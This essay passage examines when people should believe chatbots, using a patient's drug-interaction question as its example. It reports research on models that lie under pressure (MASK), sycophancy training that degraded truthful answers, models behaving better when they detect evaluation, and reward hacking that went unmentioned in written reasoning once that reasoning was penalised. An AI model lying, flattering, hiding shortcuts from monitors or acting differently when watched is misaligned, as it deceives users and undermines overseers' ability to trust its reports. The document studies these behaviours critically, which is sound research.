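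The two definitions can conflict. Suppose the chatbot says the medicines are dangerous together, and the patient replies that her neighbour takes both and feels fine. If the chatbot then switches to "safe", it fails the test of challenge, although its first answer may have matched its internal state. A chatbot that invents a statistic and defends it through five rounds of questions passes that test, but its claim doesn't match its internal state. Standing firm is also good only when the challenge is weak. If the patient adds that she has weak kidneys, a good adviser reconsiders. The definition based on challenge should therefore require a model to change its answer when given good reasons, but not when the user is merely displeased. This is close to what Brandom expects of anyone who takes responsibility for a claim.

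A different difficulty with the matching definition is that nobody can read a model's beliefs directly. Researchers use substitutes, such as the answer a model gives without being pressed or the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question. These may be stable enough to predict what the model will say elsewhere, but they don't settle whether it believes anything in the sense philosophers debate.

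### The claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is, like a student who wants to sound as if he has done the reading. In 2024 Hicks et al. argued that ChatGPT is a bullshitter. Its developers built it to produce text that resembles human writing, so on their view even a database would only help it produce more convincing text. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) reports that Hicks et al. also distinguished "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) puts more of the blame on later training, arguing that any process that rewards claims for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy, produces bullshit even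 if there is no bullshitter.

Liang and colleagues turned this into something they could measure. For each statement they recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to its being true, and whether the model then claimed that it was true. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability and the claim. If the model asserts what it finds probable and denies what it finds improbable, r is close to +1 and the index is close to 0. A systematic liar has an r close to −1 and also scores close to 0, as Frankfurt would want, because its claims still depend on what it takes to be true. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the probabilities.

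Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in a simulated shop, where a customer wanted a particular feature but could see only the price. Sometimes the AI assistant could see that the cheapest product had the feature, sometimes it could see that the product lacked it, and sometimes it had no information. They compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b were as follows.

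| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

By these figures, a "yes" from the assistant had a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 before the training, enough to take a customer from even odds to 88% confidence that the product had the feature. After the training, the ratio was about 1.4, and a "yes" would take her only to 59%. The assistant still had the information, but Liang and colleagues found that training had mainly weakened the connection between what the model took to be true and what it claimed.

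This counts against the 2024 argument as a general account of chatbots. If indifference followed from the way developers build language models, the assistant should have been about equally indifferent before and after the training. Hicks et al. could reply that the untrained assistant only tracked the truth without caring about it, as a thermometer does. That may be so, but a customer deciding whether to believe a "yes" only needs the assistant to track the truth. The models were small and are now old, and few developers would reward only a customer's immediate satisfaction, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current chatbots.

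The models in *Assertion and Belief* held other speakers to a norm of sincerity. This norm fitted the models' judgements better than a rule allowing people to assert whatever their evidence justifies.

### The same question with and without pressure

A model that gets more facts right will look more honest on any test that only counts correct answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complained that developers often reported such tests as measures of honesty, and designed a test that separates honesty from accuracy. Their paper, *The MASK Benchmark*, counts a model as inaccurate if what it believes is false, and as lying if it states something other than what it believes in order to make someone else believe it. A model can therefore be accurate without being honest, or the reverse.

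Their test has about 1,500 examples, each built around a fact that people can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) It works in three steps:

1. The model answers a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false.
2. It answers neutral questions about the same fact in separate conversations. If the answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that it has no belief on the matter.
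3. Another model works out what each answer commits the tested model to, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral ones.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure used in the test. In one, private instructions give the model certain facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. In another, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Another checks whether the model will stick to a falsehood it has already produced, so a small part of the test also covers sincerity under challenge.

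On *The MASK Benchmark* in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was openly honest in more than 46%. In the remaining examples, models evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A forum post on the benchmark says only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, not that it declines.

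A reader of that post objected to the scoring. Ren and colleagues define honesty as the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%. Excluding evasions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest 63% of the time instead of 73%. Which figure matters depends on the listener's situation. A patient who gets a vague answer knows she hasn't learned anything and can ask someone else, so for her an evasion is much less dangerous than a lie.

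Later results vary widely between models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Code World Model, a programming model, an honesty score of about 45%. Most of the models it compares scored similarly, but OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public part of the test on 12 models in August and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high. It also had the models play impostors in a social deduction game, and found no significant link between a model's honesty score and how often it won by deceiving the others. With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a real link.

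Other experiments suggest that models giving false answers under pressure often have the true ones available. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it wrote raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%, with larger gains for known facts than for statistics. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), researchers told a Llama model to lie about 100 questions, and it made plainly false claims 68.4% of the time. Prompting it to be honest lowered this only to 55.7%, whereas editing a small part of the network lowered it to 8.3% and raised correct answers from 32% to 92%. A random edit of the same size hardly helped. Since no one taught the model new facts, it must already have had most of the answers.

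MASK is less clear about intent. Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intention to make someone believe a falsehood, but they did not test for that intention. They treated it as enough that a false answer to their prompts would plausibly mislead somebody. In many examples the person misled is someone other than the user, such as a reader of a false press statement that the user knowingly requested. The patient's position is closest to the examples in which private instructions direct the model to work against the user. A pharmacy could, for example, instruct its chatbot to play down a side effect of a profitable medicine, and the patient would never see the instruction.

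Tests of how models behave are also becoming less reliable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (November 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same statement made almost no difference to the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these findings very tentative, and they come mostly from a single task.

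Anthropic's own audits support the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes what the model does. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test record comes from a different situation than the patient's, and she can't simply apply the likelihood ratio to her own case.

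### Stated confidence and telling people what they hope to hear

A chatbot can be accurate on average and still mislead people about which of its answers to rely on. A speaker is well calibrated if her confidence matches her accuracy, so that about 90% of the claims she makes with 90% confidence are true. Calibration is useful to a listener who has no other record to rely on, but it isn't enough. If a chatbot called every pair of medicines safe and always stated the true proportion of safe pairs as its confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated but would give a patient no evidence about her own pair in particular.

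Sincerity and calibration can fail separately. A model might give a claim an internal probability of 60%, which is about right, but state it with complete assurance. Its words then misrepresent its internal state, which was mostly the problem in the simulated shop. Or the internal probability might be too high, so the model reports its confidence sincerely but still misleads people. The forum study *Why do models task game*, mainly about DeepSeek v4 Pro, found signs that overconfidence goes together with other faults. Its example of overconfidence is a model's response to a question about a nonexistent command-line tool. The study raises the possibility of a general "propensity to bullshit" but allows that the developer's priorities might explain the pattern instead.

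Even a sincere statement of confidence can mislead a listener who misinterprets it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight people a conversation about a medicine's side effects in which the chatbot displayed its confidence. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but a patient who assumed the chatbot had double-checked would skip a check that the confidence display was never meant to replace.

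Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, reduces the reliability of some answers more than others. Customers in the simulated shop hoped to hear "yes", and after the training, a "yes" from the assistant was almost no evidence that a product had a given feature. But the assistant said the feature was missing in 25.8% of the cases where it was missing and in only 1.2% of the cases where it was present. A "no" was therefore about 21 times as likely when the feature was missing as when it was present, compared with about 17 times before the training. The increase may be due to chance, because the 1.2% figure is very uncertain, but a "no" was clearly still good evidence after the training.

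If the patient asks "These are fine together, aren't they?" and the chatbot says no, she has a strong reason to ring the pharmacy. If it says yes, she has learned much less than she would from a neutral question. She can also ask again in a new conversation as if she hoped for the opposite answer. This would show her whether the answer depended on what she seemed to want, though it wouldn't give her an independent second opinion.

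### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that this helps models solve harder problems and lets safety researchers look for signs of trouble. If the written reasoning were a sincere report of how the model reached its answer, a listener could check the reasoning as well as the answer.

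Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google did not use the run for any released model. During the run, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

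Anyone who had counted mentions of cheating would have concluded that the model was improving. But at the beginning of the run, a reader who found no mention of a shortcut in a piece of reasoning could have been about 90% confident that the model hadn't taken one, and by the end she could have been only 73% confident. These figures assume that she starts at even odds and that the model never mentions a shortcut it hasn't taken. The reasoning was still useful, because a mention was as informative as ever and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

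The finding also shows why a listener needs to know how developers trained a model before she treats its reasoning as a report of how it reached its answer. The reasoning has some chance of being accurate if training neither rewards nor penalizes its content. But if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model will produce more of it, whether or not it is accurate.

A model's written reasoning may become misleading even if developers don't penalise it directly. The replication study *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The model still learned to hack, while its written reasoning described solving the problem. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which makes omissions easier. Some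 reasoning may never be written down. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra uses a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of steps.

### When insincerity weakens a reason to believe

An insincere speaker can still be a good source. Lackey's teacher Stella does not believe what she teaches about evolution, but her pupils still learn from it. A chatbot could be in a similar position if its training text treated two medicines as safe together and a current database listed the combination as dangerous. If it checked the database and answered "dangerous", it would depart from the "safe" it would otherwise say, and the patient would be better off. One might reply that the chatbot has changed its mind, and Ren and colleagues kept prompts that offer new evidence out of MASK for that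 reason. The patient is protected in either case because the answer follows the facts.

Insincerity lowers the patient's warrant when whatever makes the model's words depart from its internal state also makes them less accurate. The wish to please had this effect in the shop, and an operator's private instructions could have it in a pharmacy. The chatbot's general record on drug interactions would then be a poor guide, because it might be excellent on every medicine except the one the pharmacy most wants to sell. Merely learning that such instructions exist would give the patient a defeater for the chatbot's answers about that medicine, even if the next answer happened to be true.

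A patient who monitors a chatbot's answer for signs of insincerity, as Elizabeth Fricker recommends, is unlikely to discover the pressure on it, because the chatbot may give no such signs. Evasiveness is a partial exception. Ren and colleagues found that models often avoid committing themselves under pressure, so a patient who gets a vague reply to a simple question about safety has some reason to wonder why.

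For Moran, sincerity also matters because a speaker who gives her word claims to have a justification. If a chatbot tells a patient that her medicines are safe and that it has checked a database when it has not, its claim to have that justification is false even if the medicines are safe. The patient may then believe something true because of a check that never happened, and she would cite that check if a friend questioned her.

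### Statements a model makes about itself

Some of an AI model's statements are about itself, such as "I have checked the database", "I'm not certain" and "I find this interesting". A listener doesn't need the model to be sincere when it talks about medicines, as long as what it says is reliable. But a statement about the model's own states is true only if it matches those states, so it can't be accurate without something very like sincerity.

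Some of these statements are fairly easy to check because there is something besides the model's word to compare them with. When peralice looked at Fable 5.2's work, the code showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones they actually used, and the difference mattered. Until then, the model had appeared to solve its tasks honestly, and the automatic graders that marked it as cheating had seemed to be at fault. Ren and colleagues asked models after a test whether they had lied, and the models' admissions supported the test's verdicts.

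Petruzella sorts self-reports into four kinds: reports of limits and uncertainty, of preferences, of feelings such as interest, and of conscious experience. People accept reports of uncertainty as useful data but tend to dismiss reports of feelings and conscious experience altogether. Petruzella suspects they do so out of convenience, since a report of experience, unlike one of uncertainty, might create moral obligations. Petruzella proposes assessing such reports by the standards people apply to other testimony, but leaves open how much to believe them.

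Petruzella also describes a "credibility trap", in which a model's statements about its own consciousness are suspect however its developer trains it. Whether the model is trained to deny that it is conscious, to express uncertainty, or to say that it is conscious, it may just be saying what it was trained to say.

Training a model to give particular answers doesn't by itself seem to make those answers worthless. Developers train models to answer questions about drug interactions, and those answers can be informative because someone can find out which medicines are dangerous and reward the model for getting them right. Developers can also compare how uncertain a model says it is with how often it is wrong. But nobody can check whether a model has experiences, so training can only make it say what the developer expects or prefers. If a model would deny being conscious whether or not it was,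 its denial isn't evidence either way.

A model's claim to be conscious, made despite its training, would not be much better evidence than a denial. Its training text is full of people describing what they feel, so it could produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Petruzella is right that this is no reason to refuse to investigate, and a denial should not escape suspicion because it is convenient. But asking the model again won't help. A listener would need evidence about the model's internal states from a source other than its own statements, and an agreed account of which internal states amount to experience.

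## Experiments that change only the author label

Tests of a chatbot can show how much patients should believe it, but not how much they will. To find out whether people treat the same words differently when they think an AI wrote them, researchers give everyone an identical text and randomly choose which author to name. They tell some readers that an expert wrote it, tell others that an AI did, and name no author for the rest. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) calls this a pure attribution design. Much of the earlier research compared texts by people with different texts by machines, so readers could have been reacting to the writing instead of the author. With identical text and random labels, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the label.

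This design can measure how much less readers trust a text when it is labeled as AI-written, but it can't show whether they are right to trust it less. That depends on how accurate human and AI authors usually are, which an experiment with a single text can't measure.

A label also has no effect on readers who don't notice it. Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people to read a very short story. Afterwards, 43 of them could not say who the author was supposed to be, although 42 of those 43 had understood the story.

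### Policy messages that persuaded under every label

In one large experiment, the label made no detectable difference to how persuasive a message was. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to each rate their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a persuasive message written by GPT-4o, and rate their support again. Few people hold strong views on these policies, which included paying salaries to college athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

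The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it, but the AI label reduced the shift by only 1.04 points compared with the human label and increased it by 0.11 points compared with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it.

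The label may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with the human label runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80, so the AI label could have removed nearly 30% of the average shift without the experiment detecting it. When Gallegos and colleagues left out readers who disbelieved their label, the estimated loss rose to 1.82 points and came close to significance. That estimate may be too high, because they asked about the author only after people had read the message. Readers who found the message weak might have been more likely to doubt that an expert wrote it, and leaving them out would make the human label look more effective than it was. Older participants responded significantly worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points.

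The messages were also arguments. A reader convinced by an argument is relying partly on her own judgement, whereas a patient who reads only that her medicines are safe together has to rely on the source. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that logical, fact-based writing may be credible whoever wrote it. Their readers still had to take the messages' facts on trust, so the result is relevant to testimony, but it probably understates how much an author's identity matters when the author gives no reasons.

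### Headlines, health advice and people who admit to using AI

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, did find a penalty for the AI label. They ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each participant saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts and rated either how accurate they were or how willing they would be to share them. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had reworded half of each group. An AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Labelling a headline as false lowered ratings by 9.33 points, so readers did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

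Gallegos and colleagues could have missed a penalty up to about that size between their AI and human labels. Between the AI label and no label, their interval allowed a loss of at most 1.73 points, which is somewhat smaller. The comparison is rough, since rating a headline's accuracy is different from changing one's mind about a policy, but the two results conflict less than they appear to.

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, reports a similar figure for health advice. The researchers showed 1,500 Americans four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health authority, on topics such as melanoma and strep throat. As far as the researchers knew, the posts were made without AI. A notice saying that AI had generated or edited them lowered their credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, about 3% of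 the scale's range. Credibility remained around 6 out of 7.

Long and colleagues also gave readers a short quiz on the posts and report that those who saw the notice retained 17% less. This seems to overstate the loss. Judging by their statistical model, the odds of a right answer fell by 17%, which is a drop of roughly three percentage points, given that people answered about 79% of the questions correctly overall. The notice itself probably didn't distract people, because readers who saw a notice that looked the same but denied any use of AI learned as much as those who saw no notice.

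In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann studied how admitting to AI use for one's own work affects trust, with tasks ranging from writing and analysis to art. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every experiment, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute much of the loss to reduced legitimacy, roughly a sense that the person has not done the work properly.

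### Whether readers doubt the author or the claim

Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person who used AI, while Gallegos and colleagues measured support for a policy. One can change without the other. A patient might think less of a pharmacist who relies on a chatbot and still believe that her medicines are safe. Altay and Gilardi describe an experiment by Toff and Simon in which Americans found news articles less trustworthy when a label attributed them to AI, but no less accurate or fair. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Rae in which readers thought that writers who used AI were less qualified and had made less effort, but trusted the quality of the text just as much.

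In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) argue that most research on AI persuasion measures only changes in attitude and ignores whether people regard the practice as legitimate. Such research could miss cases where a campaign persuades people with an AI-written message but loses their goodwill.

A short story makes no claim for readers to believe, so fiction almost completely separates the effect of the author from that of the claim. After excluding people who failed their checks, Todasco and Cesare had 254 readers, who each read one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale, readers gave the stories an average of 4.72 when they were labelled as written by a human, 4.52 when they were labelled as written by Claude and 4.37 when no author was named. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and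 the experiment was too small to detect a slight penalty for the AI label. But the label greatly changed readers' guesses about how long the story took to write, which were typically 148 minutes for the human and six for the AI. Whatever the label, readers who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more.

The distinction between trusting an author and believing a claim explains why Schilke and Reimann found a large, consistent loss of trust while Gallegos and colleagues found no clear loss of persuasion. It doesn't explain the results for headlines and health posts, because readers in those studies rated the claims themselves as less credible.

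### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment tested whether readers were imagining more automation than had taken place. Some participants saw only the label, while others also read a definition of it. In the weakest definition, AI had only improved the text's clarity and style. In the middle one, it had written a first draft, and in the strongest, it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Readers became more sceptical only if they had no definition or the strongest one. So people who see "AI-generated" seem to assume that nobody supervised the AI. That assumption matters for accuracy, because an editor might have caught mistakes, and for whether anyone will take responsibility for the text.

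That explanation does not fully fit the results of Long and colleagues. It implies that a label admitting only to light editing should do little harm, but their posts lost at least as much credibility when the notice said that AI had edited them as when it said that AI had generated them. The two studies' results may differ because Altay and Gilardi explained what the AI had done, while Long and colleagues changed only one word, which readers could easily overlook or interpret in their own way.

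In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Some articles had no notice about AI, some had a one-line notice, and others had a detailed notice with a list of what the AI had done, a statement that human journalists or editors had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors. Readers trusted articles with the one-line notice about as much as articles with none, but the detailed notice lowered both their trust and their willingness to subscribe.

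This result counts somewhat against the view that readers mainly want a person to take responsibility for the text, since only the detailed notice named such people. Perhaps a paragraph about AI at the top of an article makes readers think about AI more than it reassures them. Forty people are also too few to establish much. About two thirds of them said they preferred the detailed notice even though it made them less trusting, which can be a sensible preference.

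### Suspicion in a mixed set of texts

Another explanation for the mixed findings is the replicant effect, named after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. It comes from a 2019 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb profiles, all written by people. According to Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, readers trusted hosts less when a label said they had used an AI writing assistant. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, stresses that the effect arises when readers believe that AI wrote some of the texts and people wrote others. If all the texts come from the same kind of source, readers can't use the source to choose between them.

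The replicant effect fits two of the main results well. Each of Gallegos and colleagues' participants read one policy message with at most one label, and the AI label did no clear harm. Altay and Gilardi's participants saw labelled and unlabelled headlines together, and rated the labelled ones lower. But Long and colleagues gave each reader four health posts with the same notice, or four with none, and the notice still lowered credibility. So a label can lower credibility even when readers don't see labelled and unlabelled items together. One could reply that readers still compare the posts with human advice, because they know that most health advice comes from people. But the same would then be true of policy messages, and the replicant effect would no longer explain why the label did them no clear harm.

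A study by Akpinar and colleagues suggests how suspicion of AI authorship may affect trust in texts written by people. They asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to judge scientific abstracts. A person had written some, a small language model had written others from the full paper, and the rest were written by a person and edited by the model. Half the readers knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The guessers were right 35 times out of 98, about what chance would produce. The table gives the average trust ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2.

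| Who wrote the abstract | Readers had to guess | Readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| A person, with AI editing | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| An AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

On these figures, disclosure raised trust mainly in abstracts that a person had helped write and barely changed it in those an AI had written, although Akpinar and colleagues conclude that it raised trust even in the AI-written ones. Not knowing who had written each abstract may have lowered readers' trust in all of them, and learning that a person had written or at least drafted one may have restored their trust in it. With so few readers, the results only suggest this explanation, but they are what we would expect if hidden AI text makes honest human text harder to accept.

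Outside the laboratory, a low opinion of a text can also lead readers to suspect that AI wrote it. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-generated. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers gave evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean little more than "shallow". In a label experiment, the label comes before the reader's judgment, but a reviewer who calls a book both shallow and machine-made may have decided it was machine-made because it seemed shallow.

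### Disclosing at once and being found out later

Long and colleagues also tested what happens when readers learn that an organisation has not disclosed its use of AI. One group read the CDC's posts without any notice and rated their credibility. The researchers then told these readers that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using AI to write such posts and had decided not to say so. This group rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than readers who had seen the notice from the start, and also thought it less transparent. Disclosing at once lowered the posts' credibility a little but harmed the CDC's standing much less than the later revelation did.

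Schilke and Reimann also found that exposure by a third party damaged trust more than a person's own admission did. Both results fit the view that people object to concealment itself, not only to AI. They don't settle whether concealment wrongs anyone, since people can resent something that does them no wrong. They also don't show that readers stopped believing what they had read. Long and colleagues' readers rated the posts before learning of the supposed concealment, and the researchers didn't ask them to rate the advice again.

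Readers who saw no notice didn't suspect AI, and denying its use brought no significant advantage over silence. An organisation that cares only about being believed therefore has an incentive to say nothing about using AI if it expects never to be caught. A pharmacy could draw the same conclusion about its chatbot, although it would be risking its pharmacists' reputations as well as its own.

### A known chatbot with a hidden aim

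Researchers have also studied a kind of concealment that an author label would not reveal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Everyone knew that it was a chatbot. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers secretly instructed some users' chatbots to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only in passing and when a conversation offered a natural opening. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them ended with one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

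The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the tenfold difference seems to come from how much argument each group met, rather than from whether people could see the arguments coming. Although the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage the subject, 40% of users with the modified chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. Users whose chatbot favoured the policy had three such conversations on average, and those whose chatbot opposed it had fewer than two. Even if the entire effect fell on the 60% who met the topic, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them. But a passing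 remark is much less than a whole conversation, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade.

A smaller test within the same study supports this reading. Velez and colleagues similarly instructed some chatbots to present social media favourably, and paid users to discuss social media with them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation on basic income, and a good part of the effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is loose because the topics differ, but a slanted chatbot evidently had more influence when the conversation was certain to reach the topic of its slant.

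Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments exaggerate the political danger from chatbots, because few people bring up politics with them. That is a fair conclusion about politics, but it is less reassuring for patients. Someone who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about a medicine has already raised the subject, so a chatbot instructed to favour a profitable product could promote it in its answer. Labelling the chatbot as an AI would not warn her, because she already knows it is one and needs to know whose interests it serves.

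### Whether the discount follows the truth

If readers' discounts tracked accuracy, an AI label should lower belief more for false statements than for true ones, or at least more for unreliable sources than for reliable ones. In the headline experiments, the label made readers more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Altay and Gilardi found that it lowered belief in true headlines about as much as in false ones. In two earlier experiments with 4,034 Americans, Longoni, Pennycook and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject a headline, whether true or false, when they thought an AI had written it.

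That could still be reasonable if AI headlines outside the experiment were false more often, since readers couldn't be expected to know that the researchers had made half the headlines in each group true. But then it would be odd for the penalty to disappear when a definition said that AI had written only the first draft, unless readers were confident that an editor would remove the errors.

*Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang's study of science posts on Chinese social media, found that a label meant to help people spot misinformation made it harder. GPT-4 wrote eight posts about topics such as food safety and eye disease, four of them accurate and four based on rumours that experts had debunked. Each of 433 participants rated all eight, with a red warning that AI had generated the text randomly assigned to some of the posts. The warning lowered the credibility of the accurate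 posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, and also as cold, which makes a careful explanation less believable. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in the West. A simpler possible explanation is that the warning just made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that earlier readers found credible and false ones that those readers found fairly hard to believe, so greater uncertainty would have pulled both sets of ratings towards the middle. The result comes from eight posts on two broad topics, which is too few to show that AI labels generally make falsehoods more believable.

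Labels can also mislead people about texts and pictures that don't carry them. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims paired with those images, as intended. But the labels also made people more doubtful of true claims paired with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images. People had begun to treat an image's origin as a sign of whether the claim was true.

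There is still some case for the discount, because readers often give unlabelled AI text credit that it hasn't earned. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared political paragraphs that people had written themselves with AI versions that the same people had been free to edit. Readers who weren't told which was which rated the AI versions more informative by 23.4 points out of 100, and their supposed authors more confident and better educated. In a further test with 8,798 readers, the more the AI had distorted how a writer came across, the more readers trusted the writer and the more the text persuaded them. In a study of unlabelled LinkedIn posts by Joos and colleagues, readers on the whole trusted AI-revised posts no more or less than the originals, but they gave higher ratings when the researchers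 had asked the AI to add an idea of its own, which the human author had neither supplied nor checked.

An AI label might therefore remove some confidence that polished writing had wrongly added. Altay and Gilardi's figures partly fit this. Without labels, readers rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions of the same stories, on a six-point scale. The label lowered ratings of ChatGPT's headlines, for accuracy and sharing taken together, by 0.17 points, roughly cancelling an advantage that came from wording alone. But it also lowered ratings of human headlines, which didn't have that advantage.

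People do not always discount what an AI says. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments by Tormala and Lu in which people were more open to a political argument against their own side when they thought an AI had written it. They were also more willing to share such arguments and felt less hostile towards their opponents. A reader who suspects a human opponent of wanting to win may listen to the same argument from a machine. That could improve her judgement if her suspicion was unfair, but it leaves her less guarded if somebody has set up the machine to persuade her.

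Checking sources would help readers tell true claims from false ones better than trusting all AI-labeled text less. In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, readers could spend a token to see which news story an article was based on. They did so least often when there was no notice about AI, more often with a one-line notice, and most often with a detailed one. But many said in interviews that they had checked mainly because the topic interested them, and a token revealed only the original story's headline and publisher.

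Part of the penalty may have nothing to do with accuracy. Schilke and Reimann found that people who considered AI accurate still lost some trust in those who used it, though less than others did. A client may reasonably want a consultant's own effort even if a machine's work would be just as good, but that is harder to defend as a reason to doubt what the consultant says. Writing for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and perhaps more reliable. Altay and Gilardi ran their first experiment in 2023 with headlines by GPT-3.5, and most of the larger label experiments date from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated those experiments with the much better models of late 2026. If the penalty is still the same, it can't have been following accuracy very closely.

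A more direct test would vary the source's record as well as the label. Researchers could tell some readers that a source had been right about 95 of its last 100 similar claims and others that it had been right about 70, then describe the source as a person to some of each group and as an AI to the rest. If readers believed the record and still trusted the person more than an equally accurate AI, the gap would have to come from something other than accuracy, such as wanting a speaker who can be held to account.

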